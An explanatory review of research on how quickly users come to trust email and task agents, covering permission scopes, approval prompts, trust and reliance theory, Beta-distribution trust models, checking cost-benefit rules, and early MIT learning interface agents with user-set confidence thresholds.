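# How quickly users come to trust email and task agents, and how they keep control of them

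## What users hand over to an agent and how trust in it is measured

An AI agent is software that takes actions for a user, such as sending a message, moving a meeting or changing a file, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. Some users let an agent act alone within days of first trying it, while others approve every step or refuse to hand anything over. Researchers describe these differences in terms of trust, reliance and oversight, though some use these words interchangeably, as people do in everyday speech.

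In email, for example, Anthropic's AI model Claude can connect to a user's Gmail account. It can then search and read mail, write drafts, apply labels, and send, reply to or forward messages, according to Anthropic's support page *Use Google Workspace connectors*. Anthropic's published tool list also includes creating filters and moving messages to the trash. Claude gained the ability to send email in August 2026, as Schoon reported in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*. Users disagreed about whether they wanted it, judging by TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply*. By default, Claude asks before sending each message. Users can change that, but on company plans the account's owner decides whether they may.

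Google splits access to a user's mail into separate permissions. The narrowest let an app see only a message's labels and headers, not its text. Others allow reading, labelling or sending. A broader one lets an app read, compose and send mail, and the broadest also lets it delete mail permanently. No permission covers drafting alone, because the one that lets an app manage drafts also lets it send mail. A user who wants an agent only to write drafts therefore depends on the agent's maker to prevent it from sending mail.

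These powers differ a lot in how easily a user can undo a mistake. A user can fix a wrong label in a second and recover a deleted message from the trash, but sending an email is irreversible once it reaches the recipient. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had students use an agent to email a professor because the message can't be taken back and reflects on the student.

By the end of 2026, agents can do much more than handle email. Claude can also create and delete calendar events, answer invitations, and share or trash files. Google's Gemini Agent works in a live web browser and runs recurring tasks on a schedule. OpenClaw, the open-source agent in the student experiment, runs on the user's own computer, where it can execute commands, change files and send messages through WhatsApp or Telegram. Many people still have a more limited form of AI in their inbox. In November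 2026, Google extended Gmail's built-in summaries and drafting help to more work and school accounts, but users still send the emails themselves (Sood, 2026, *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users*).

Delegation means handing an agent a task and the authority to carry out some or all of its steps. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from taking advice, because the system also plans and acts. It describes delegation in terms of who does the work, how closely the person and agent collaborate, who leads, and who has the final say. A user can hand over nearly all the work and keep the final say, for example by approving a finished reply with one tap. Much of the older research on trust covers only advice, where a person accepts or rejects a recommendation, so it is somewhat uncertain how well its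 results apply to agents.

### Trust, reliance and the gap between them

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by the engineers Lee and See. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to its mistakes. Reliance is what the person then does, such as letting the agent send a reply or writing it by hand. Lee and See connect the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention may or may not lead to behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but not use it, because they lack the time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Someone who trusts an email agent completely may still type a two-line reply because explaining it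 to the agent would take longer.

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the agent is at the task. Lee and See plot the user's trust against the system's real capability. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, overtrust is above it, and distrust is below it. They use "resolution" for how finely trust follows capability. If an agent that used to misfile one email in a hundred starts to misfile one in five, and the user's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. They use "specificity" for how far a user trusts particular functions rather than the system as a whole. Specificity matters for email because the same agent may be excellent at finding an old invoice and clumsy at declining an invitation.

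Poor calibration can show up in behaviour as over-reliance or under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. With an agent, these become relying on it where it is wrong and not using it where it would do well. Lee and See describe an older case of over-reliance, in which the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe under-reliance in some paper mills, where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

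Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will get good results, but Raees and Papangelis consider this mere compliance, because the person has not told good recommendations from bad ones. Requiring users to make that distinction seems right for a doctor with a diagnostic aid, but too strict for a user who lets an agent label newsletters unchecked, since a wrong label does almost no harm. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about AI use, calls reliance appropriate when trust changes with evidence about the system's performance and the user's action fits the risk of the task.

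People do not always rely most on the sources they trust most. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science about explanations from AI and from human experts. The students thought poorly of the AI but relied on it anyway. One knew that it made mistakes but liked being able to check it in private, and admitted, "I use it way more than I probably should." Another called it "terrible at math" but used it at two in the morning because nobody else was awake. The students trusted teaching assistants' knowledge but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent.

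Eight interviews can show that such people exist but provide little evidence of how common they are. The researchers also relied on students' descriptions of their habits rather than observing them. But wider research has found a similar pattern. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average, so more trusting people do not necessarily depend on automation more. Individual studies vary, and *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites one that found a strong link between the two and several that found large gaps.

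Survey answers are a weak guide to what someone will let an agent do, but inferring trust from behaviour is risky too. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out that one person may rely on a system because they think highly of it and another may rely on it while doubting it, and an observer who sees only the decision cannot tell which is which. For example, two users might both switch on auto-approve, which lets an agent act without asking about each action, one because they trust the agent and the other because they are tired of clicking.

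### Four ways to keep an agent in check

Oversight is everything a user does to control an agent. The options differ mainly in when the user steps in, and that timing largely determines which mistakes they can catch.

A user can set limits in advance, for instance by granting permission to read mail but not to send it. The mail provider rejects any request outside the permission, so a read-only agent cannot send mail even if its code makes the request, according to Nylas' *OAuth scopes for email explained*, a software vendor's guide. Limits prevent whole classes of error, including ones the user never thought of, and they need no attention while the agent works. But they take effort to set up and make the agent less useful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this trade-off for the company's programming agent, Claude Code, where an isolated workspace is safe but someone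 has to configure it for each new capability. Limits also don't prevent bad actions within the permitted area, so an agent allowed to send mail can still send a rude reply.

An approval prompt asks the user to allow one particular action, so the user can spot a wrong recipient or tone before an email is sent. The user can't catch a mistake that the prompt doesn't show, such as the agent overlooking an earlier message in the thread. Each prompt also takes the user's attention, and the agent has to wait for an answer. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop looking closely at what they approve. Users of Claude Code accept 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Plan review takes less attention because the user reads the agent's list of intended steps once, before it starts, and can change or reject it. Claude's Auto mode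 replaces the user's approval with an automated check, which Anthropic warns can miss risky actions. Users who want to decide for themselves can set a tool to "Always ask" where that option exists.

Watching an agent and interrupting it works well for long tasks that go wrong gradually, such as a search through the wrong folder or a bad rewrite of a file. But the user has to be present and act before the agent finishes, which is hard when the task is sending a single email. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* tells users not to schedule important or sensitive tasks, because someone who is offline when a task runs may be unable to stop it.

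Finally, the user can check afterwards by reading the sent folder or looking through what the agent filed. This is the easiest check to fit into a day, since the user picks the time and can review fifty actions at once or just a sample. The user can then undo whatever is reversible, but if an email has already arrived, they can only apologize and set tighter limits for next time. Checking afterwards also depends on a decent record. Claude's answers link to the emails it used, which helps, but Pochampally and colleagues complain that users of current agents cannot review a structured log of what the agent did and why.

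People can combine these controls, for example by letting an agent read and label email freely while approving every outgoing message, so it is hard to judge their trust from any one control. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024) lists reduced oversight among the behaviours that researchers take as signs of trust. But a user who stops approving each step may have started watching the agent instead, and a study that counts only approvals would record that change as a large increase in trust.

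### What "quickly" can mean

One natural measure of how fast a user comes to trust an agent is the time until the first unsupervised action, meaning the number of days or tasks before the agent does something without the user approving it or watching. The two counts can differ widely, since one person may give an agent fifty tasks in a week and another may give it one. Researchers can get either count from usage records that begin on the user's first day, or from studies that follow individuals over weeks. An hour-long experiment identifies only the users who let the agent act unsupervised within that hour. Users who never do so have to stay in the calculation as "not yet", or the average will overstate how quickly users come to trust the agent.

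Default settings can make this measure unreliable. Claude Code used to ask for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting, so users had to choose to let it run alone. In August 2026 Anthropic made Auto mode the default on several plans. A new user's agent may now act without asking for approval on its first task, even though the user never chose that setting.

Tracking the rise in permissions takes longer, because a user may spend weeks going from letting the agent apply labels, perhaps, to letting it reply to colleagues and then to anyone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) does something close to this for Claude Code by comparing how often people with different levels of experience use full auto-approve. Company records like these are large and show real behaviour with real consequences. But users who reach several hundred sessions are the ones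 who did not give up, so part of any rise may come from doubters dropping out. The records also reveal little about users' motives. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, points out that such data capture what users say next but mostly miss their private beliefs and later decisions.

Speed can also mean how quickly a user returns to the earlier level of trust, or of delegation, after the agent makes an error. Laboratory experiments are good for measuring this because the experimenter decides when the failure happens. In a 1992 experiment, which Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant for 60 trials over three days. A pump failed on trials 26 and 40, and participants rated their trust after every trial, with visible dips at both failures. *Impact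 of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports an experiment in which thirty people rated their trust in a robot from 0 to 100 as it delivered materials. Trust fell by 19.5 points to 57.0 when the robot failed and rose to 65.6 after it apologized, so the apology recovered 44% of the loss. These ratings were collected minutes apart, and they don't show whether the same people would hand the robot another delivery. For an email agent, a comparable measure of delegation would be the number of tasks before a user who had gone back to approving everything stops doing so.

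A single trust rating at the end of one session cannot show how trust changes, because there is no earlier rating to compare it with and no later one to show the effect of a mistake. Yang and colleagues describe two people who give the same rating at the same moment although their trust is changing in different ways. In the OpenClaw experiment, Pochampally and colleagues asked 20 students to rate the agent after each of five tasks in about 45 minutes, with separate questions about how much they trusted it and whether they wanted it to ask before acting. Short sessions like this are useful for comparing tasks, such as an email and a file search, but they cannot show which students would have switched off the approval prompts by the third week.

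A shorter trust questionnaire helps because researchers can repeat it, but a questionnaire alone is not enough. *Beyond AI Literacy* describes a 12-item trust scale and a three-item version of it, and scores on both moved when experimenters changed how trustworthy the system was. Three questions are few enough to ask every week. Researchers should first ask them before the user has tried the agent, since people differ in their propensity to trust, a general tendency to trust machines, and someone who starts high has less room to gain trust. Researchers also need a record of behaviour, because people misremember and what they report matches what they do only imperfectly, according to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025).

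## Models of why some users come to trust faster than others

Two people who start using the same email agent on the same day may differ in how much they already trusted such software, how strongly each good or bad result changes their minds, and how much trouble it is to keep checking the agent's work. Any of these differences could lead one of them to let the agent act alone weeks before the other.

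Hoff and Bashir (2015) give the broadest theory in *Trust in automation: integrating empirical evidence on factors that influence trust*, a review of 127 studies. They sort the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general propensity to trust automation, which varies with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, risk, mood and self-confidence. For example, someone with eighty unread messages may let an agent reply, then take back control when the inbox is quieter, although neither their personality nor the agent has changed. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, at first from its reputation or from similar products, and later from its performance.

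The layers overlap. In a University of Tsukuba thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Lee (2020) points out that a person's disposition also affects how dependable a system seems once they use it. The layers are a useful list of things to measure, but they don't specify how fast trust grows.

Merritt and Ilgen (2008) distinguished the trust people bring to a machine from the trust they develop through their history with it. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, cites their work for the observation that early trust is vague, unstable and quick to change with new information, then settles as people gain experience. So a user's propensity to trust should matter most in the first days with an agent, when the user has little else to go on.

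People who trust automation readily may still monitor it carefully. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting to what a machine can do, though they present this as a guess that needs testing. If they are right, some users who let an agent handle their email early on will also be quick to take back control.

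### Muir's stages

In 1994 the psychologist Bonnie Muir proposed that trust in a machine grows in stages, an idea she took from research on close relationships between people. The first stage is predictability, when the machine behaves consistently in a given situation. The second is dependability, when the user feels able to rely on the machine as a whole. The third is faith, the expectation that the machine will also do well in situations that past experience doesn't cover. With an email agent, a user would first notice that it always files the same newsletter in the same place, later rely on it for the whole inbox, and finally let it answer a kind of message it has never handled.

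In 1996, Muir and Moray tested whether trust in automation rests first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith. People running a simulated milk pasteurization plant showed the reverse order. Faith best predicted overall trust at the beginning, followed by dependability and then predictability. Lee and See connect this to the written description of the automation's purpose that the operators received, which gave them a reason for faith before they had any evidence. They conclude that the three are different kinds of grounds for trust and need not come in a fixed order.

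Later work has not supported either order. *Revisiting Trust in Machines* proposed to repeat the pasteurization experiment and predicted that faith would come first again. But when Lee ran the experiment with 12 male students, and then again with engineering students, dependability was generally the best predictor from the start. The same happened in a driving simulator. In a group of 12, a few unusual people can change which factor predicts best, so these results don't establish a new order, but they are evidence against the idea that every user has to go through the same stages. Someone who already knows the company behind an email agent may start with a lot of faith, and could let it send mail on the first day.

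### Counting successes and failures

Neither the layers nor the stages give a number of emails. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a model that can. They represent a person's trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust), whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. Roughly, a is the person's stock of good experience and b their stock of bad experience. The mean of the distribution is the predicted level of trust:

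mean trust = a / (a + b)

In the model, each user starts with their own values of a and b, which come from their earlier experience of automation. Each success adds a weight s to a and each failure adds a weight f to b, and these weights can also differ between users.

Guo and Yang chose this form because it fits three findings from earlier experiments. Trust after a task depends on trust before it, failures usually change trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes with experience. The form produces the third pattern because adding 1 to a total of 400 changes the mean much less than adding 1 to a total of 4.

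Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, each switch off approval prompts once their mean trust, a/(a + b), reaches 0.9. Ana starts at a = 2 and b = 2, a mean of 0.5, and adds 1 to a for every email the agent handles well. She reaches 0.9 after 16 successes, when a = 18 and b = 2. Ben starts at a = 8 and b = 2, a mean of 0.8, and adds 2 to a per success, so he reaches 0.9 after 5. If the agent handles ten emails a day for each of them, all of them well, Ben switches off the prompts on the first day and Ana on the second.

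Then the agent sends something to the wrong person, and the failure adds 2 to b for both of them. Their trust falls to 18/22, or about 0.82. To get back to 0.9 with b = 4, each needs a = 36, which takes Ana 18 more successes and Ben 9.

Ben's higher starting trust does not help him recover faster after a failure. If Ana had also started at a = 8, she would have reached the bar after 10 successes instead of 16, but she would still have needed 18 more to recover from the failure. A user exactly at the bar needs 9 × f/s successes to recover, which depends only on how heavily they weigh failures relative to successes. A user who starts delegating quickly may therefore still be slow to regain trust after a failure.

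The weights also determine where trust ends up. Guo and Yang show that if an agent succeeds at a constant rate r, mean trust approaches

rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

and the starting values drop out. If successes and failures weigh the same, trust settles at r, the agent's true success rate, which is calibrated trust. If failures weigh more, it settles lower. With an agent that handles 92% of emails well, Ben's trust would settle at 0.92 and Ana's at about 0.85. Ana might pass the bar during a lucky run, but in the long run she would go back to approving everything, while Ben would leave the prompts off. For her trust to settle at 0.9, the agent would have to succeed about 94.7% of the time. What looks like slow trust in her case would really be a standard that this agent doesn't meet.

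Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials. The drones searched for threats and were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each trial. The model learned from each person's first ten ratings and then received a new rating every ten trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models, which the researchers had simplified to use the same information. With a new rating only every 25 trials, the model's error rose to 0.085. For most participants, the drones' failures affected trust more than their successes did.

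### Bayesian decision makers, disbelievers and oscillators

The model predicted some people's trust much better than others', and Guo and Yang used these differences to sort people into three types. Bayesian decision makers change their trust roughly as the model predicts. Disbelievers report low trust throughout, and four of the 39 participants almost always did so. Oscillators' trust rises and falls in ways the model cannot predict.

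Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, looked for these types in a larger group, with a less accurate detector. Their 130 participants, with an average age of about 23, used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an automated detector indicated whether a person appeared in any of four drone photos. It was right only 62% to 70% of the time. Participants could accept its result or switch screens to check the photos themselves, but the circle kept drifting while they looked. After each of the 100 trials, they learned whether the detector had been right and then rated their trust.

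| Type | Participants | Trust at the start | Added to a per success | Added to b per failure | Trials checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision maker | 91 (70%) | 0.64 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 51% |
| Disbeliever | 25 (19%) | 0.18 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 78% |
| Oscillator | 14 (11%) | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 54% |

The starting trust in the table is the ratio of each group's average starting values. Disbelievers differ from Bayesian decision makers in both factors that affect how quickly they come to trust. They start with low trust, and one failure weighs as much for them as fifteen successes. With those averages, a disbeliever's trust would settle at 0.9 only if the machine succeeded about 99.3% of the time. This extrapolates far beyond the reliability Chung and Yang tested, but it suggests why an agent that satisfies most users might never satisfy a fifth of them.

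The fitted numbers are a poor guide to how many emails a real user would need. Starting from its average values, even a Bayesian decision maker would need about 420 successes in a row to reach a trust level of 0.9, and a disbeliever nearly 7,000. This is because the sum of a and b determines both how slowly trust moves and how tightly a person's ratings cluster around the predicted value, so anyone who gives steady ratings gets a large sum and looks like a slow learner. The oscillators' tiny weights are similarly misleading, because their trust moved a lot but the model could not explain the movement by the detector's successes and failures.

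It is also unclear how real the types are. Chung and Yang grouped people by their average trust and by how badly the model predicted it, so "oscillator" partly means someone whose trust the model predicts badly. Such a person might be fickle, or might be reacting to something the model leaves out, such as whether the detector missed a threat or raised a false alarm. Another study, which Chung and Yang describe, divided drivers into two groups rather than three. The confident group started with more trust, lost it more slowly and recovered more of it than the skeptical group. This split may be more relevant to email, because two Bayesian decision makers can still gain trust at very different speeds.

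The same three patterns turned up in a different task. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, had 45 people play a soldier searching 100 simulated houses with a drone. The drone advised them whether to enter each house directly or send in an armoured vehicle first, which protected the soldier but took about ten seconds. The researchers counted the advice as a success if following it would have given a better combination of health and time than ignoring it. Similarly, in email, a blunt but quick reply may be a success for one user and a failure for another. Users who seem to weigh failures differently may instead differ in which outcomes they count as failures.

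The most consistent clue to a user's type was their expectations of automation, which were lower among disbelievers than among the other two types in both experiments. General propensity to trust was a weaker guide, and the types showed no statistically significant difference on it in either experiment. In Chung and Yang's experiment, disbelievers averaged 3.05 out of 5 on this trait and Bayesian decision makers 3.29. Bhat and colleagues found disbelievers somewhat less agreeable, but Chung and Yang did not. Chung and Yang compared the types on 28 traits and found seven differences, one or two of which could easily be due to chance.

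They also built a decision tree that predicts a person's type from those seven traits with 70% accuracy. Always guessing "Bayesian decision maker" would do about as well, since 70% of the participants were of that type. The tree found 88% of the disbelievers and all of the oscillators, but they tested it on only 26 people, whose data had also helped determine which traits went into it. A maker of email agents would probably learn more about how cautious a new user is from the user's first ten tasks than from a personality questionnaire.

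Differences between people also show up with AI assistants that can act. Among 73 students managing a website, individual differences accounted for about half the variance in use of an assistant, according to Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*

### When checking is worth the trouble

A trust level of 0.9 is a convenient place to draw a line, but real users have no reason to share one. Whether to read a draft before it goes out also depends on what a mistake would cost and how long reading takes. A simple expected-value rule covers this. Checking pays when

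q × d × L > c

where q is the probability that the agent has made an error, d is the share of errors the user would catch by checking, L is the loss that catching one prevents, and c is the cost of the check.

Two more invented users, a club secretary and a lawyer, both believe that their agent gets 5% of emails wrong. Both need half a minute to read a draft, and both would catch 80% of errors. Dealing with a bad email takes the secretary about ten minutes of apologies and the lawyer about an hour. For the secretary, checking saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4 minutes per email on average, less than the half minute it takes. For the lawyer, it saves 2.4 minutes. The secretary should stop checking and the lawyer should carry on, although they trust the agent equally.

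The rule also determines when each should stop checking. Checks are no longer worthwhile for the secretary once the probability of an error falls to 6.25%, and for the lawyer once it falls to about 1%. Suppose both start with Ana's a = 2 and b = 2, add 1 to a for each success, and take b/(a + b) as the probability of an error. With no failures, the secretary stops after 28 emails and the lawyer after 188. At ten emails a day, that takes the secretary about three days and the lawyer nearly three weeks, yet the two would score identically on a trust questionnaire throughout. This may be one reason why Patton and Wickens found such a weak link between trust and dependence.

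Anything that makes checking harder also makes it stop being worthwhile sooner. If the lawyer's drafts get longer and take two minutes each to read, checking stops being worth the time once the error probability falls to about 4%, which happens after 44 emails instead of 188. A tired user who skims and catches only a fifth of the errors also gains less from each check, and may be better off checking fewer emails properly. For actions the user can easily undo, L is small, so checks stop being worthwhile much sooner. Designers can apply the same comparison to the agent's questions, and have it ask only when a mistake would do more harm than the interruption.

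In Chung and Yang's experiment, everyone had to neglect the circle to look at the photos. The disbelievers checked most, which hurt their tracking. They scored 562 out of 1,000 for it, compared with 695 for the Bayesian decision makers, and their detection scores were not significantly better. They probably caught more of the detector's errors, but they lost points by taking longer to report threats. But they finished more confident in their own performance, and some email users may keep checking for that feeling.

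Checking also shows the user how good the agent is, which the rule leaves out. Participants in these experiments learned the outcome of every trial whether they had checked or not. But an email user who stops checking may never learn that a reply mildly offended a client. Suppose Ana's agent gets 5% of emails wrong. If she reads everything, her trust settles at about 0.90. If she stops reading, her trust rises to about 0.98, because she notices only one error in five and counts the rest as successes.

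Reliability may also matter less to the decision than all these models assume. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. Many kept using chatbots after serious errors because AI made them feel more capable.

### When developers respond to how much users check

A company has less reason to spend money on safety if its customers never check the agent's work, so the agent's error rate may depend on how its users behave. In the models so far, that rate was fixed and users discovered it. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model this dependence with evolutionary game theory, in which more successful strategies spread because others copy them. They also analyse a version in which users and developers learn from their own trial and error. They define trust as checking less often, so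 an observer can measure it by counting checks.

In this model, a user meets the same developer over many rounds. The developer either pays extra to make a safe product or makes an unsafe one and risks a penalty. Some users always adopt the technology and never check it, and some never adopt it. Others adopt it, check every round, and stop using it if they find it unsafe. A "trusting" user also starts by checking every round, but checks only occasionally after a set number of safe rounds in a row, and returns to constant checking on finding anything unsafe. A distrustful user mostly stops looking for improvement after enough unsafe rounds.

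An example with invented numbers shows the appeal of the trusting strategy. Suppose the user checks the first ten of 100 rounds and then one round in ten. With a safe developer, that user makes 19 checks on average instead of 100. If a safe product earns the user 10 points a round, an unsafe one loses 10 and each check subtracts 1, the trusting user earns an average of 9.81 points a round with a safe developer, and a user who never checks earns 10. With an unsafe developer, the user who never checks loses 10 points every round. The trusting user loses 10 points only once but, under the model's rules, keeps checking, and so loses an average of 1.1 points a round. Trusting after a trial period therefore earns more on average than never checking if more than about 2% of developers are unsafe.

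The safer developers become, the less users gain by checking. Users therefore drift towards never checking, and once they stop, an unsafe product earns its developer more than a safe one unless the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety. Bashir and colleagues find three long-run outcomes: unsafe products that nobody adopts, unsafe products that nearly everyone adopts, and safe products that nearly everyone adopts. The last requires a penalty larger than the extra cost of safety, and checks that are easy enough for users to make at least now and then. In the trial-and-error version of the model, a mix of user strategies is also important for keeping products safe.

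The model makes the strong assumptions that a developer is either always safe or always unsafe and that a check always reveals which. Email agents make occasional mistakes, so the model is poorly suited to checks of whether a particular draft is right. It better fits checks on, say, how a company handles mail data. The model also assumes that all users get the same benefit and that a check takes them all the same effort, so users in it can differ in how soon they stop checking without differing in personality or needs. People who trust an agent from the first day may be relying on other people's checks, which give the developer a reason to be safe.

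### Predictions for email agents

Nearly all the evidence behind these models comes from machines other than email and task agents. The Beta model's data come from simulated drones, and Muir's stages come from a milk plant. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, 2017) reports that most research on trust in automation comes from specialised fields such as aviation and the military. Email also differs in ways that affect the Beta model's mathematics, for which Guo and Yang assume that every task clearly succeeds or fails, that the person finds out at once and that the machine's ability stays constant. An email reply can be slightly too stiff, its consequences may appear a week later, and the company may replace the underlying AI model overnight. Guo and Yang's participants also completed 100 trials in about an hour, with at most a small bonus at stake.

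Some of the predictions are still precise enough to test on email agents. The Beta model predicts that the order of successes and failures doesn't affect how much a user trusts the agent in the end. If an agent makes one mistake in fifty emails, the user should end up trusting it equally whether the mistake came on the second email or the fortieth. Researchers could check this by planting a harmless mistake early or late in a test mailbox. If early mistakes lower trust more even after fifty emails, the model is wrong about first impressions, and makers would have good reason to start a new user's agent on easy tasks.

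The Beta model and the trusting strategy in *Trust or Check?* also differ on how an experienced user responds to a failure. In the Beta model, Ana's trust is 0.98 after 100 good emails, and one failure lowers it only to 0.96, so she would leave the prompts off. A user who follows the trusting strategy would go back to checking everything until the agent had completed a full run of good emails, no matter how long it had worked well before. Usage logs could distinguish the two if they recorded the agent's errors and the user's settings, and if the user had noticed the error.

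The checking rule is probably the easiest to test. Researchers could give some users a short summary of each draft's recipient, attachments and promises, and others only the full text. If the summary lets people catch as many errors in less time, those who get it should take longer to stop checking, even if both groups report the same trust. Researchers could also vary the stakes. The same person should keep approving each email to clients long after they have started letting the agent email colleagues without approval. If neither change makes a difference, people are probably following habit or the agent's default setting.

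Researchers could test whether trust rises simply because users have stopped looking. They could ask people who have switched off approval to estimate their agent's error rate, then go through their sent folders with them and count the actual errors.

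## Early email and calendar agents that let users set the limits

By the early 1990s, researchers were building email and calendar agents, and some let the user decide how confident an agent had to be before it acted alone. In *Learning Interface Agents* (1993), Maes and Kozierok describe two they built at the MIT Media Laboratory. A "mail clerk" filed messages and marked those that needed a reply, and a calendar manager responded to invitations and helped find times for meetings.

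Earlier mail agents relied on rules that users had to write. Object Lens users had to notice that a rule would help, express it in an abstract language and update it as their habits changed. Other agents used knowledge that an engineer had built in, and couldn't adapt to individual users. The MIT agents instead learned by watching the user. Maes and Kozierok expected this to work only where people repeat themselves a lot and differ from one another. If everyone filed mail the same way, built-in knowledge might work better.

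### From past cases to a confidence score

Each time the user dealt with a message, the mail clerk stored the user's action along with features of the situation, such as the sender, the other recipients and the keywords in the subject line. When a new message came in, it looked up the most similar past situations, usually five. It measured the distance between two situations as a weighted sum of the differences between their features, giving more weight to features that had predicted the user's actions well. It then scored each possible action by adding up 1/distance for the retrieved situations in which the user had taken that action, and predicted the action with the highest score.

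The agent also calculated how confident it was. Pieced together from the authors' definitions, the formula is

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) / (d₂/n₂)) × t/m

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest case with the predicted action, and n₁ is the number of nearby cases with that action. d₂ and n₂ are the corresponding values for cases with any other action, and n₂ is at least 1. The agent considers m cases, of which t are closer than a fixed maximum distance. A negative result counts as 0. If every stored case has the same action, the part in the outer brackets counts as 1.

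Fleming and Cohen, in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems* (1998), give an example that is hard for such an agent. A user files everything from David Fleming under "David" and everything with the subject "Hockey pool" under "Hockey", and then David writes about the hockey pool. The sender and the subject have nearly equal weights, 0.90 and 0.88. The four nearest past messages are two from David on other subjects, at distances of 0.871 and 0.889, and two about the hockey pool from other people, both at about 0.909. "David" wins by 2.27 to 2.20. But the formula gives a confidence of only

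(1 − (0.871/2) / (0.909/2)) × 4/4 = 0.04

Now suppose David writes about lunch. That subject has never predicted a folder, so it gets little weight. Four of the five nearest messages are from David, the closest at a distance of 0.06. The fifth, at 0.96, is from someone else and was filed in a different folder. The confidence is now (1 − (0.06/4) / (0.96/1)) × 5/5, or 0.98.

The last part of the formula keeps a new agent's confidence low. If the agent has seen two messages and the user filed both in the same folder, its confidence is 1 × 2/5, or only 0.4.

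The user sets two thresholds on this score. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggests the action. Above a higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and adds the action to a log that the user can read at any time. With filing thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9, the agent would do nothing with the hockey message, file the lunch message itself, and make a suggestion for a message with a confidence of 0.4.

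Each type of action has its own thresholds, much as today's permission settings can differ between tools. A user can therefore require more confidence for actions that are hard to reverse. The calendar agent's design also allowed for other conditions, such as letting it answer on its own only when the meeting was at least a certain time away.

Users could correct the mail clerk by telling it not to repeat an action, or teach it with a made-up example. To have all mail from one person filed together, they could create a dummy message with only the sender filled in and drag it to the right folder.

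### Tests on an invented research group

Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, tested the calendar agent on simulated data. They invented a professor, her director and six students, modelled mostly on real people, and wrote several months of meeting requests and each invitee's response. Seven agents tried to predict the responses.

The agents' first five predictions were essentially random, but mistakes became much rarer after that. The agents gave high confidence to most of their correct predictions and low confidence to almost all of their wrong ones. They also twice negotiated a meeting time for the whole group. Everyone could accept both meeting times, though the second was less convenient for two people.

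The thresholds only work if the agent is more confident in its good predictions than in its bad ones, and in this test it largely was. But the simulated users couldn't come to trust the agent, so the test couldn't show whether people would hand over more work as an agent improved. Maes and Kozierok also reported encouraging results for the mail clerk, but no real users had tried it yet. They expected agents to learn more slowly from real people, because people are inconsistent.

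A real user would also have needed help to choose the thresholds, because a confidence score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the agent is right nine times out of ten. Kozierok and Maes planned to show users a graph of their agent's right and wrong predictions, with the confidence of each, so that they could see the confidence level above which it stopped making mistakes.

### Whether an agent should start out modest

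The MIT agents were meant to earn their powers the way a new human assistant does. Maes and Kozierok presented this partly as an answer to the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who favoured direct manipulation, in which the user starts every action and monitors what happens. He had argued that sophisticated, autonomous agents would make users feel they had lost control and no longer understood what was going on.

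Maes and Kozierok found this objection convincing against agents that are highly capable and autonomous from the start. They replied that an agent that learns gradually gives people time to work out how it makes decisions. It can also explain a suggestion by pointing to a similar case in which the user did the same thing. The user controls the thresholds and can refuse to delegate anything. Maes and Kozierok also doubted that direct manipulation alone would be enough as more untrained people used computers for more tasks.

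This reply seems to address users' control of the agents better than their understanding of them. Fleming and Cohen complained that the MIT agents communicated too little for users to understand or trust them. With the hockey message, for example, the agent would probably do nothing, and the user would have to notice that the message was still in the inbox.

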